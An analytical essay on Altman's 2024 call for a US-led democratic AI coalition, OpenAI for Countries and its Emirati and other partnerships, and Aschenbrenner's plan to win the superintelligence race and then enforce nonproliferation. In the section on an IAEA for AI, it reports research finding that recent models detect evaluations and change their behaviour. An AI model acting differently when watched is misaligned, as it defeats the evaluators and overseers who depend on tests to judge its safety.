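# Sam Altman and OpenAI on a US-led coalition for democratic AI

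## Altman's 2024 case for a US-led coalition

Sam Altman is co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In "Who will control the future of AI?", an opinion article published in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, he called on the United States to lead a coalition of like-minded countries that would keep democracies ahead in artificial intelligence.

OpenAI uses *democratic AI* to mean AI that people build and use in line with democratic principles: users are free to direct it, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete freely. It uses *authoritarian AI* to mean AI that a government uses to consolidate its power. In practice, Altman had countries in mind more than kinds of software, with the United States and its allies on one side and China above all, but also Russia, on the other. The *lead* he wanted to protect is easiest to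 think of as the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability.

### The argument, step by step

Altman's argument has five steps, according to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) and Axios's *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*.

1. The United States leads in AI but could lose that lead, because authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to catch up.
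2. Whoever leads will decide how the world uses AI.
3. Authoritarian leaders would use that position badly. They would keep the scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves in order to strengthen their rule. They would force American and other companies to hand over user data, and they would build new spying tools and cyberweapons.
4. The world will get one of these futures or the other. "There is no third option," Altman wrote.
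5. So democracies have to form a coalition, and the coalition has to stay ahead.

To support the first step, Altman pointed to Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI will "become the ruler of the world", and to China's plan to lead the field by 2030. Both show ambition, but they don't show that either country was close to leading. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024) cited Stanford figures showing a wide gap in AI investment in 2023, with over $67 billion in the United States and close to $8 billion in China. Spending is a poor measure of capability, though, and analysts expected the Chinese figure to rise quickly.

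For the second step, Altman drew on history, arguing that early fibre-optic and coaxial cable put the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades and gave it its present lead in AI. That supports the idea that early builders profit, but it is weaker evidence that they decide how everyone else uses the technology, since China built a heavily censored internet with the same kinds of cable and the same protocols.

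The dangers in the third step also arise from opposite policies, hoarding AI and exporting it. A government that keeps its AI at home has little power over a foreign company's user data. It gains that power by selling or hosting the technology abroad. A regime could keep its best systems and export the rest, but then the threat to other countries would come mostly from the exports.

The argument depends mostly on step four. If a third outcome were possible, such as rivals agreeing on limits, staying ahead would be one aim among several and might interfere with the others. Altman had raised similar possibilities himself in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that major governments might set up a joint project, or that developers might agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year. China might never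 join such an agreement, but in 2023 Altman was treating the option as open.

### The four measures

**Security.** Altman wanted government and industry to develop better cyberdefences and data-centre security to stop hackers stealing training data or *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so one theft could wipe out a lead that took years to build. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company met the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). A company at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, but keeping out a capable state requires a higher level.

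Altman wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" in AI and asked policymakers to help companies build far more data centres and power plants. He said this would create jobs and a new industrial base, and he also wanted the United States to train more AI researchers and engineers. Belfield projects that, if past trends hold, a single training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, about what a city of a million people uses, and need tens of millions of top-end chips.

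Altman also pressed this measure hardest in a phone interview with Axios the day before publication. He said he was grateful for some activity in the White House and Congress, but added, "I don't think we're seeing the level of seriousness that this warrants." He said state governments had to do more on data centres, power, water and manufacturing. He admitted that such work is difficult and slow, and saw that as a reason to start at once. The presidential election was a little over three months away, and he expected the winner to face substantial decisions about releasing AI into the world.

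Altman used **commercial diplomacy** to mean a policy on *export controls* (government limits on supplying technology abroad, here mainly AI chips) and on foreign investment in the global build-out of AI. It would include rules about which chips, training data and code can be kept in the data centres that other countries are building. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes this as a call for additional controls. The passage that Axios quoted is milder: Altman asked for "clarity around how the United States intends to implement export controls". A company that hopes to sell AI services around the world has good reason to want predictable rules, whether or not it wants strict ones. Altman also said the point was to export values along with the technology, an idea that OpenAI later turned into a programme called OpenAI for Countries.

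**Global norms.** Altman's last measure was a way for the world, including the global south, to agree on how to develop and deploy AI, as McKay reported in *Sam Altman Advocates for U.S. Leadership in AI Development*. Altman suggested an investment fund into which committed countries would pool money. He also named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) as possible templates. He wrote that the IAEA was "just one potential model", according to Axios in *Sam Altman's China plea* (2024).

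### What an IAEA or an ICANN for AI would do

The two bodies have very little in common. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is part of the United Nations system. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state consents to these checks by signing a safeguards agreement, and then declares its nuclear programme. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, the agency tests those declarations against everything else it can learn, plans and carries out inspections, and draws a conclusion about the state every year. About 182 countries had such agreements in 2024, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025).

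The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can detect violations but cannot punish them. If its 35-nation board thinks a state is breaking the rules, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, but the agency's authority ends there, as Wasil and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Iran is the standard example. Inspectors found it in violation, and sanctions followed. These led to a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018. In June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the board about uranium particles at three undeclared sites and a stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Israel began bombing Iran days later.

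OpenAI's 2023 proposal applied to *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. An international authority would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. The power to restrict deployment goes beyond any power the IAEA has over reactors.

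Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, responded to Altman's earlier version of the inspection idea by arguing that AI and nuclear technology are too different. The usual form of this objection is that software is intangible and uranium is not. Belfield replies that although a trained model may be intangible, training it takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity. He adds that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, fewer than make any of the sensitive goods in the nuclear trade. He concedes that his case weakens if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduce the need for giant data centres.

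Belfield's reply works for counting training runs, but it works less well for judging what a finished model can do, which is what a safety standard would be about. A kilogram of uranium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present, but Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Rost adds that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this.

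ICANN is a California nonprofit that the US government helped set up in 1998 and oversaw until 2016. It coordinates the internet's address book, so that a domain name takes every user to the right machine. Businesses, technologists, civil-society groups and governments make its policy by consensus. ICANN says it is "not the Internet content police".

If a company planned to train a larger AI model than any before it, a body modelled on the IAEA would require the company's government, under an agreement already signed, to declare the training run in advance. Inspectors would check the chips and power use at the data centre and report any mismatch to a board of states. The board could take the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. Under a body modelled on ICANN, there would be no inspections. Developers, researchers, campaigners and officials would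 agree on technical standards, such as how to test a model or report a fault, and the company would follow them because its customers and partners did. This second kind of body would be much easier to set up, but it would have no power to stop a determined company.

It might not even get that far. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford with long experience inside ICANN, argued in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, published on CircleID, that AI lacks the conditions that made ICANN succeed. Domain names have to be unique, so everyone needs the same coordinator, and the fees for names fund it. People in the 1990s also wanted a single internet, whereas hardly anyone wants a single AI and most governments favor having a national one.

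Neither model fits easily with a coalition of like-minded countries. The IAEA is useful because its members include the states that worry each other. An AI inspectorate made up only of democracies could not inspect the data centres that worried Altman, and one that included China would begin to look like the third option he had ruled out. Even wide membership does not guarantee action, as Wasil shows in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024). After the chemical-weapons inspectorate found Syria in violation in 2021, the Security Council blocked tougher measures, with Russia backing Syria. Altman still named the IAEA as a model, alongside aviation safety and financial rules, when he proposed a US-led standards forum in the Financial Times in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

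### The first criticisms

Some critics looked at what OpenAI stood to gain. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to make the AI sector a "national champion", an industry the state subsidises because national power supposedly depends on it. Bade said every emerging technology sector does this. Later critics were harsher. A critic interviewed by The Diplomat (2025) said that Altman waves "the China card" whenever AI companies come under scrutiny, and in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, Wright (2025) called alarm about China a smart lobbying tactic for big AI companies.

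This criticism of Altman's motive may be right, and OpenAI would certainly have gained from more data centres and power plants. But China's intentions don't depend on whether OpenAI profits from warning about them. Altman's interest matters more on questions where readers have little besides his judgement to go on, such as how much new infrastructure would be enough.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, noticed that Altman did not mention the climate, although AI uses immense amounts of electricity. This omission doesn't undermine the case for a US lead, but it adds an environmental drawback to his second measure. She also wrote that Altman worried about hackers taking training data from AI companies, but not about AI companies "stealing training data from the people who created it". Whether such use is theft is legally disputed. Her remark is still relevant to Altman's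 argument, because he was offering to export democratic values, yet the people whose work trained the models had no say in how it was used.

Jason Green-Lowe, head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, criticized the op-ed on the day it was published. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, he agreed that better cybersecurity and clear export controls were needed, but he called the safety part "vaporware", the industry's word for a product that is announced but never ships. He said Altman was asking for no immediate regulation, only for investments that would help his business and for an international body that might exist some day.

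Three of Altman's four measures would help the coalition get or stay ahead. Only the fourth could deal with dangers from the systems themselves, and there he listed possible approaches without choosing one. He wrote that the world could not minimise AI's risks unless the democratic vision prevailed. Even if he is right, winning is only a precondition for safety. Trying to win may also reduce safety. Axios remarked the same morning that the pressure to move faster than authoritarian rivals competes with the need for care. Altman had been more specific in 2023, when he described an authority with powers of inspection, but he meant it for the future and did not want such rules for the systems of the day.

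Neither Altman nor OpenAI seems to have answered these critics directly, but the company's actions over the next five weeks partly addressed the charge of vagueness. It endorsed three Senate bills, one of which would set up standards and evaluation tools for AI, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*. On 1 August Altman announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next major model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported on 29 August that the agreement had been signed. These were real steps, although no law required the testing.

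In the same post, which Engadget quoted in *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman repeated a pledge to spend at least 20% of computing resources on safety "across the entire company". The original pledge, from July 2023, promised a fifth of the computing power OpenAI then had to only the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune (2024) reported that it had never received that share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

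## OpenAI for Countries: spreading American AI to partner states

On 7 May 2025, less than ten months after the op-ed, OpenAI began recruiting countries itself by launching OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with building data centres and using ChatGPT. The programme is part of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres that OpenAI had announced in January with President Trump, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Stargate's first campus was under construction in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the launch statement that many countries had asked for a Stargate of their own.

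The programme follows from the op-ed's call for commercial diplomacy. Policy analysts call the spread of AI models, chips and data centres to other countries *diffusion*. The programme is based on the assumption that diffusion helps the United States as long as the technology is American.

### The terms of the exchange

In the launch statement, OpenAI described democratic AI as AI that protects "long-standing democratic principles". Its examples were freedom for users, free competition, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The statement gives no fuller definition, so the examples have to serve as one. All three concern how people use and sell AI, not a country's elections, courts or press.

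A partner country would get data centres within its borders, which would help it keep control of its data. It would also get a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, for uses such as health care and education. OpenAI and local investors would set up a fund for the country's start-ups. In return, the partner would invest in expanding Stargate, and therefore in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase.

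Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* says that OpenAI would also work with the US government, which has power over exports, to decide where the company's technology could go. It adds that OpenAI needs to expand abroad for its massive investments to pay off.

### Keeping control of models abroad

Running a model in a foreign data centre puts its weights on machines there, where a spy or a disloyal employee might copy them. On 17 May 2025 OpenAI added a short paper on security to the launch statement. The paper's three opening principles were to extend "our technology leadership", to build a broad international coalition that promotes "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. "Our" could refer to the company or the country. The third principle limits what the coalition can offer, because partners cannot host the most advanced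 infrastructure.

OpenAI promised encryption, security features built into the hardware, and "zero-trust" design, in which every user and machine must prove its identity each time. OpenAI must directly approve any access to its information systems, intellectual property or models, and it monitors everyone who has access. It also said it would evaluate the risks of each new model before deploying it. Some models might be too risky for certain places under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

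These measures are sensible but hard to check. OpenAI did not say which places would fail the review or what finding would stop it from deploying a model abroad, and it would carry out the review itself. Belfield described weak security across the industry in 2024, which is a reason for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that same year against building any such clusters in dictatorships.

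Most of the paper is about theft, but a government with a valid contract could use the model to watch its own citizens without stealing anything. The risk review might not catch this either, since the Preparedness Framework mainly covers catastrophic capabilities such as help in making biological weapons.

### Data centres: delayed, paused and planned

The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. When Trump visited in May 2025, the two governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Belfield projects that a single training run will need that much power in 2030. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, with American partners.

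Stargate UAE accounts for one of the five gigawatts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, and the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put the cost at $30 billion and reported that the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

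The first 200 megawatts are late. As of November 2025, they were due in the first quarter of 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave the date only as 2026.

War may explain part of the delay. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that mapped its location, near an air base with American troops. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by September the Emirates was redesigning the campus. Most of it will probably become a network of sites around the country, some of them underground,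 while the first phase goes ahead at the current site with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026 and said it would proceed when regulation and energy costs allowed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*). British industry pays roughly four times as much for electricity as American industry. The project was to run 8,000 Nvidia chips in north-east England at first, and 31,000 later. By September OpenAI was looking for data-centre partners in Canada.

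*Ending the Capability Overhang*, a report OpenAI published in January 2026, includes four more national projects. The table gives the latest reported status of all six projects.

| Country | What OpenAI announced | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1 gigawatt, $30 billion | Under construction; first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 8,000 chips, rising to 31,000 | On hold since April 2026 |
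| Australia | A$7 billion campus in Sydney, which the company NEXTDC will develop | Planned (January 2026) |
| South Korea | New capacity with Samsung and SK | Planned (January 2026) |
| Argentina | New data-centre capacity | Planned (January 2026) |
| Norway | Site running on hydropower | "First European infrastructure deployment" (January 2026) |

Norway is the only one of the six that OpenAI described mainly in the present tense. Neither the January report nor the later coverage of the Emirates and Britain shows a foreign Stargate site in operation.

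### From building to adoption

Meanwhile OpenAI was making its case to other governments. In June 2025 it addressed Europe in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI*. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in the foreword that the United States and Europe had spread democratic values by building the world's financial system together. He wanted them to do the same with AI, and he urged the European Union to be ambitious with its planned "gigafactories" (very large computing centres). But almost all the proposals that follow are for America, including a national reserve of computing power modelled on the US oil reserve and special zones with faster permits for power plants and data centres.

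In August 2025 OpenAI released *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, and offered them to governments through the programme. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) argued that such models would give "swing states", countries that might choose either American or Chinese AI, a reason to choose American AI. It also argued that the country with the most widely adopted models sets the standards that others follow. A government can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so sensitive data never has to leave the country. But releasing these models is hard to reconcile with the security paper, because OpenAI cannot recall a model that a ministry has downloaded or see what the ministry does with it. The company kept its strongest models closed, which limits the danger.

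The programme changed direction in January 2026 under George Osborne, a former British chancellor who had joined OpenAI the month before. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) argued that many countries were failing to use AI that already existed. The "overhang" is the gap between what AI tools can do and what people typically do with them. He announced new work that did not require new power plants, covering education, health, skills, cybersecurity, disaster response and start-ups.

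OpenAI measured the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces while it works through a problem. Among people who pay for the same ChatGPT plan, heavy users used seven times as many as typical users. Across more than 70 countries, leading countries used three times as many per person as lagging ones. These figures measure how much reasoning the model did, which is a poor guide to how much anyone gained, and OpenAI conceded that the measure was only a proxy. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* added that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use, which the company had not mentioned.

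Chile has reached an agreement with OpenAI without agreeing to host a data centre or put money into Stargate, which were two of the main terms in May 2025. OpenAI announced the memorandum with the Chilean science ministry on 17 November 2026, with support from a US Commerce Department programme that promotes American AI abroad. The two sides will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and advise start-ups. The memorandum is non-binding and contains no commitment to invest or buy anything (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). A joint team will settle the details later.

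OpenAI counted eleven partner countries in January 2026: the six in the table plus Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland and Italy. Malta joined in May, with an agreement to give its citizens free access to a paid version of ChatGPT, and Chile brings the total to at least thirteen. Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago take part only in the education scheme.

OpenAI has passed its goal of ten projects if every country's agreement counts. But its launch statement referred to "formalized infrastructure collaborations", and only six of the thirteen countries have a data-centre project, one of which is on hold. Germany is a borderline case, because OpenAI plans to supply its government agencies through a secure cloud run by the software company SAP. The smaller agreements can still matter. In Estonia, every secondary school has ChatGPT, and OpenAI reports that over 60% of teachers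 use it weekly. OpenAI also wrote that its partnerships reach countries with more than 350 million people, but that is roughly the total population of the eleven countries, and the agreements may never affect most of those people.

### The Emirates and the word "democratic"

The United Arab Emirates is the obvious place to apply OpenAI's definition of democratic AI because it is the programme's flagship partner. It is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies with no political parties, and its national assembly can only advise.

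Users in the United Arab Emirates are only partly free to direct the AI. In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were building a ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would fit the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One source said the Emirates wanted the chatbot's political line to match the monarchy's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. The global ChatGPT will remain available, but OpenAI will adapt it to local law and notify users when content breaks the rules, so they will at least know that they have hit a restriction.

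On the day of Albergotti's report, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which said that AI should respect local laws and reflect local norms and values. Any company has to obey the law where it operates, but people in the Emirates, unlike voters in a democracy, can't change a law that restricts what a chatbot tells them.

The condition about government control looks even weaker. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company that leads the data-centre project. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI's definition calls for preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and it is hard to see who would prevent that in the Emirates, though none of this shows that the government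 has used OpenAI's models that way. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI offers to help "democratic oversight institutions" scrutinise how public agencies use AI, but the Emirates has no elected body with the power to do that.

OpenAI may also find it harder to object as more money is involved. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that the company had signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Funds from the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

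OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes free competition, yet the United Arab Emirates got its chips partly by promising to cut AI ties with China. Shutting out Chinese suppliers may be wise security policy, but it limits that competition.

Neither the launch statement nor the security paper requires anything of a partner's political system. The Emirates had to side with the United States against China and invest in American data centres. OpenAI came close to saying this in its paper for Europe, where it wrote of ensuring that the world's AI is based on "American rather than PRC [People's Republic of China] technology". In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". A ruling family that controls both the security services and the national AI company seems to be an example of such consolidation.

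Lehane defended the approach by telling Axios that the world is "going to have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic" AI, and that OpenAI had limited time to bring much of the world over to the democratic kind. When Axios asked about governments amassing control, he said, "We do want to make sure we're protecting individual freedoms."

This argument has some merit. If the Emirates had bought Chinese systems instead, their residents would probably be no freer and the United States would have lost an ally in AI. OpenAI says it has more than 3.5 million ChatGPT users there, and they may learn more from even a restricted ChatGPT than from a state-built chatbot. But these reasons for selling American AI to a monarchy would apply just as well if OpenAI dropped the word "democratic". Surveillance software also works the same whichever country it comes from.

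Some China hawks in Washington had a different worry, that building advanced AI infrastructure in the Middle East would endanger American security (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States".

### Dependence on one American company

OpenAI tells partners that they will gain control over their own AI. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said at a Fortune forum in Malaysia in May 2025. He said this held even for countries that could not afford data centres on the Emirati scale. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, was on stage with him and sounded less sure. "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," he said, and suggested that governments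 use open-source models for some services when other costs grow too high.

Kwon's comparison to a car engine omits that the buyer owns the engine, whereas a country that uses ChatGPT depends on a model that OpenAI can change, reprice or withdraw. OpenAI also decides who gets access to the model and whether the next version is safe to deploy in that country, and Washington can block the exports, so a partner has control only within those limits.

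*OpenAI en Chile*, a 2026 column in the Chilean outlet El Mostrador, warned that a state in a hurry to modernise might give one corporation too much influence over capacities and priorities that should come from public decisions. It did not object to the use of OpenAI's tools as such. The memorandum does not bind Chile to anything, so that danger is still some way off. It could grow unnoticed, however, if ministries train their staff on one company's products and design their procedures around them, because switching would then cost more each year.

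Britain has already experienced another form of dependence. OpenAI said its project there would help establish "sovereign AI capacity", then paused it because of energy costs and regulation. The pause was a normal business decision, but it meant that capacity described as Britain's own depended on a company in California.

Open-weight models are OpenAI's best answer to this objection. A government that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever OpenAI or Washington later decides. But the model would be weaker than OpenAI's best, and the government would probably still need American chips to run it at scale.

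## Aschenbrenner's plan: win first, then enforce nonproliferation

Leopold Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to lead a coalition of democracies, but he would keep the data centres at home and put the government in charge. He explained his plan in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024, a few weeks before Altman's op-ed. Under this plan, the United States would reach superintelligence well ahead of China and then use its lead to enforce *nonproliferation*, which means preventing more states or groups from obtaining a dangerous technology, as the nuclear treaty system tries to do.

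Aschenbrenner was one of the first members of OpenAI's Superalignment team. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's scorecard of his forecasts, the company dismissed him in spring 2024 after he sent its board a memo about security. He now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. It lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. His original essays gave 2030 as the date for superintelligence. The blogger points out that many of Aschenbrenner's investments would gain if governments took his advice, so he has a financial stake in his argument, as Altman does.

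### Military advantage and China's chances

Aschenbrenner starts from the claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. A country one to three years ahead in AI could then have weapons that were decades ahead.

His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the US-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

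The example shows how much an army gains from better weapons, but not how fast a lead in AI research would produce weapons that an army has built, tested and learned to use. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed this up, though he admits that "many frictions" could slow it down. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. He thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal too, by locating submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, but no war offers a precedent for that.

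He then argued that China could win. It could already make chips about as advanced as Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and he estimated that it paid only two to three times as much for the same performance. The largest future data centres might need 100 gigawatts of power, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to have much better algorithms, which might be worth as much as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought Chinese spies could easily steal them, because an insider could explain the key ideas in a one-hour call. He thought spies might also steal the model weights of an AI that could do AI research, which would be even worse.

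In a passage quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), The New Yorker counts Chinese spying on AI companies among Aschenbrenner's forecasts that have come true. But theft is only one way to catch up. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used published research and reverse engineering to develop a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, released in January 2025. Better security at American companies would not have prevented that.

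Aschenbrenner wants to "lock down" the labs and build the computing clusters in the United States, "not in dictatorships that offer easy money". In an interview he asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi is the kind of project he warned against.

### The Project

Aschenbrenner does not believe private companies can handle superintelligence. In *The Project*, the next chapter of the series, he predicts the US government will take over the work by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies might not be nationalised outright, but instead "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture that works for the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could sell civilian products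 again.

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for putting the government in charge. No company can keep out a determined Chinese spy service without help from American intelligence. Competing start-ups would find it hard to agree on a delay for safety. He also thinks superintelligence will be a weapon, and he doesn't want "random CEOs" to command it. He notes that the structures AI companies had set up to govern themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested", a reference to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and had to take him back within five days. The government, by contrast, has courts, laws and generals who can refuse illegal orders.

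That last comparison is too favourable to the government, at least for nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Moving control of superintelligence from a chief executive to a president would give it to someone answerable to voters, but could still leave one person in command. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for the Project's key officials, and says hardly anyone has worked out how such an organisation would run.

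### The coalition and the deal

The coalition would have a small inner group and a much larger outer one. Aschenbrenner models the inner group on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner would include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea because they are part of the chip supply chain, and NATO and other close allies for their industry. These countries would develop superintelligence together and act as a check on one another.

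The outer group could include countries that are not democracies. They would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not use it to attack them. In return, they would give up any superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses that could also serve military purposes. Aschenbrenner models this arrangement on the IAEA, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

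Aschenbrenner would have the United States make an offer to China and other adversaries only "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The United States would guarantee noninterference in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept nonproliferation and safety norms. He thinks they would agree because they would know they had lost, and he wants to make the offer before they try a last-ditch attack.

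The bargain is odd given his reasons for racing. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could crush dissent for ever, yet the deal would leave the dictators in place and promise not to interfere with them. He could reply that they would not have superintelligence itself. Even so, the coalition would have to decide which "peaceful benefits" a police state could not use against its own people. China would also have to trust a promise from a country that could break it with little fear of the consequences.

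Aschenbrenner says nuclear nonproliferation is the only path "that's been shown to work". But it worked on countries that did not yet have the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and the 1968 nonproliferation treaty let it keep its arsenal. In 1946, while the United States still had a monopoly, it had proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the plan failed partly because the Soviets would not stop building a bomb while the Americans had one. The Baruch Plan is the closest historical parallel to Aschenbrenner's deal, although he assumes a much larger advantage than the United States had in 1946.

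### Why he rejects an earlier treaty

Aschenbrenner calls the idea of signing a safety treaty with China before anyone wins "fanciful", though it would avoid much of this danger. He argues that by the time both governments fear superintelligence, they will also see that a few months' lead could decide which of them dominates. Each would be tempted to sign and then race ahead in secret, which arms-control specialists call *breakout*. Each would also suspect the other of doing so, and that suspicion alone might wreck the treaty.

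He supports this by comparing two kinds of arms control. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If one side had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating gained little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few in secret would have everyone else at its mercy. He thinks an AI agreement would be like the second kind, and that fast technical change would make it even less stable.

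This reasoning is sound, but only if a few months can be decisive and a country can hide a crash programme for that long. Aschenbrenner himself forecasts data centres that draw 100 gigawatts, and a programme that needs them looks difficult to hide. Cheating would be easier if a country could make the crucial advances with better algorithms on computers it already had.

### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long lead partly so that it can slow down without being overtaken. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research so fast that years of progress take months. At some point, he says, the leader might have to stop for six months to make sure it can control what it is building.

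If the rival keeps working at the same pace, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. A six-month pause would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months and turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. The table adds two other cases for the same pause.

| Lead at the start | Rival keeps going | Rival also pauses | Rival steals the weights at the start, then keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 24 months ahead | 6 months behind |
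| 2 months | 4 months behind | 2 months ahead | 6 months behind |

Aschenbrenner puts security early in the plan because theft wipes out a long lead as completely as a short one. The middle column fits his argument less well. A country with a two-month lead can take a long pause and stay ahead only if its rival pauses too, so an agreement is most useful in a close race, which is when he thinks it is least likely to hold.

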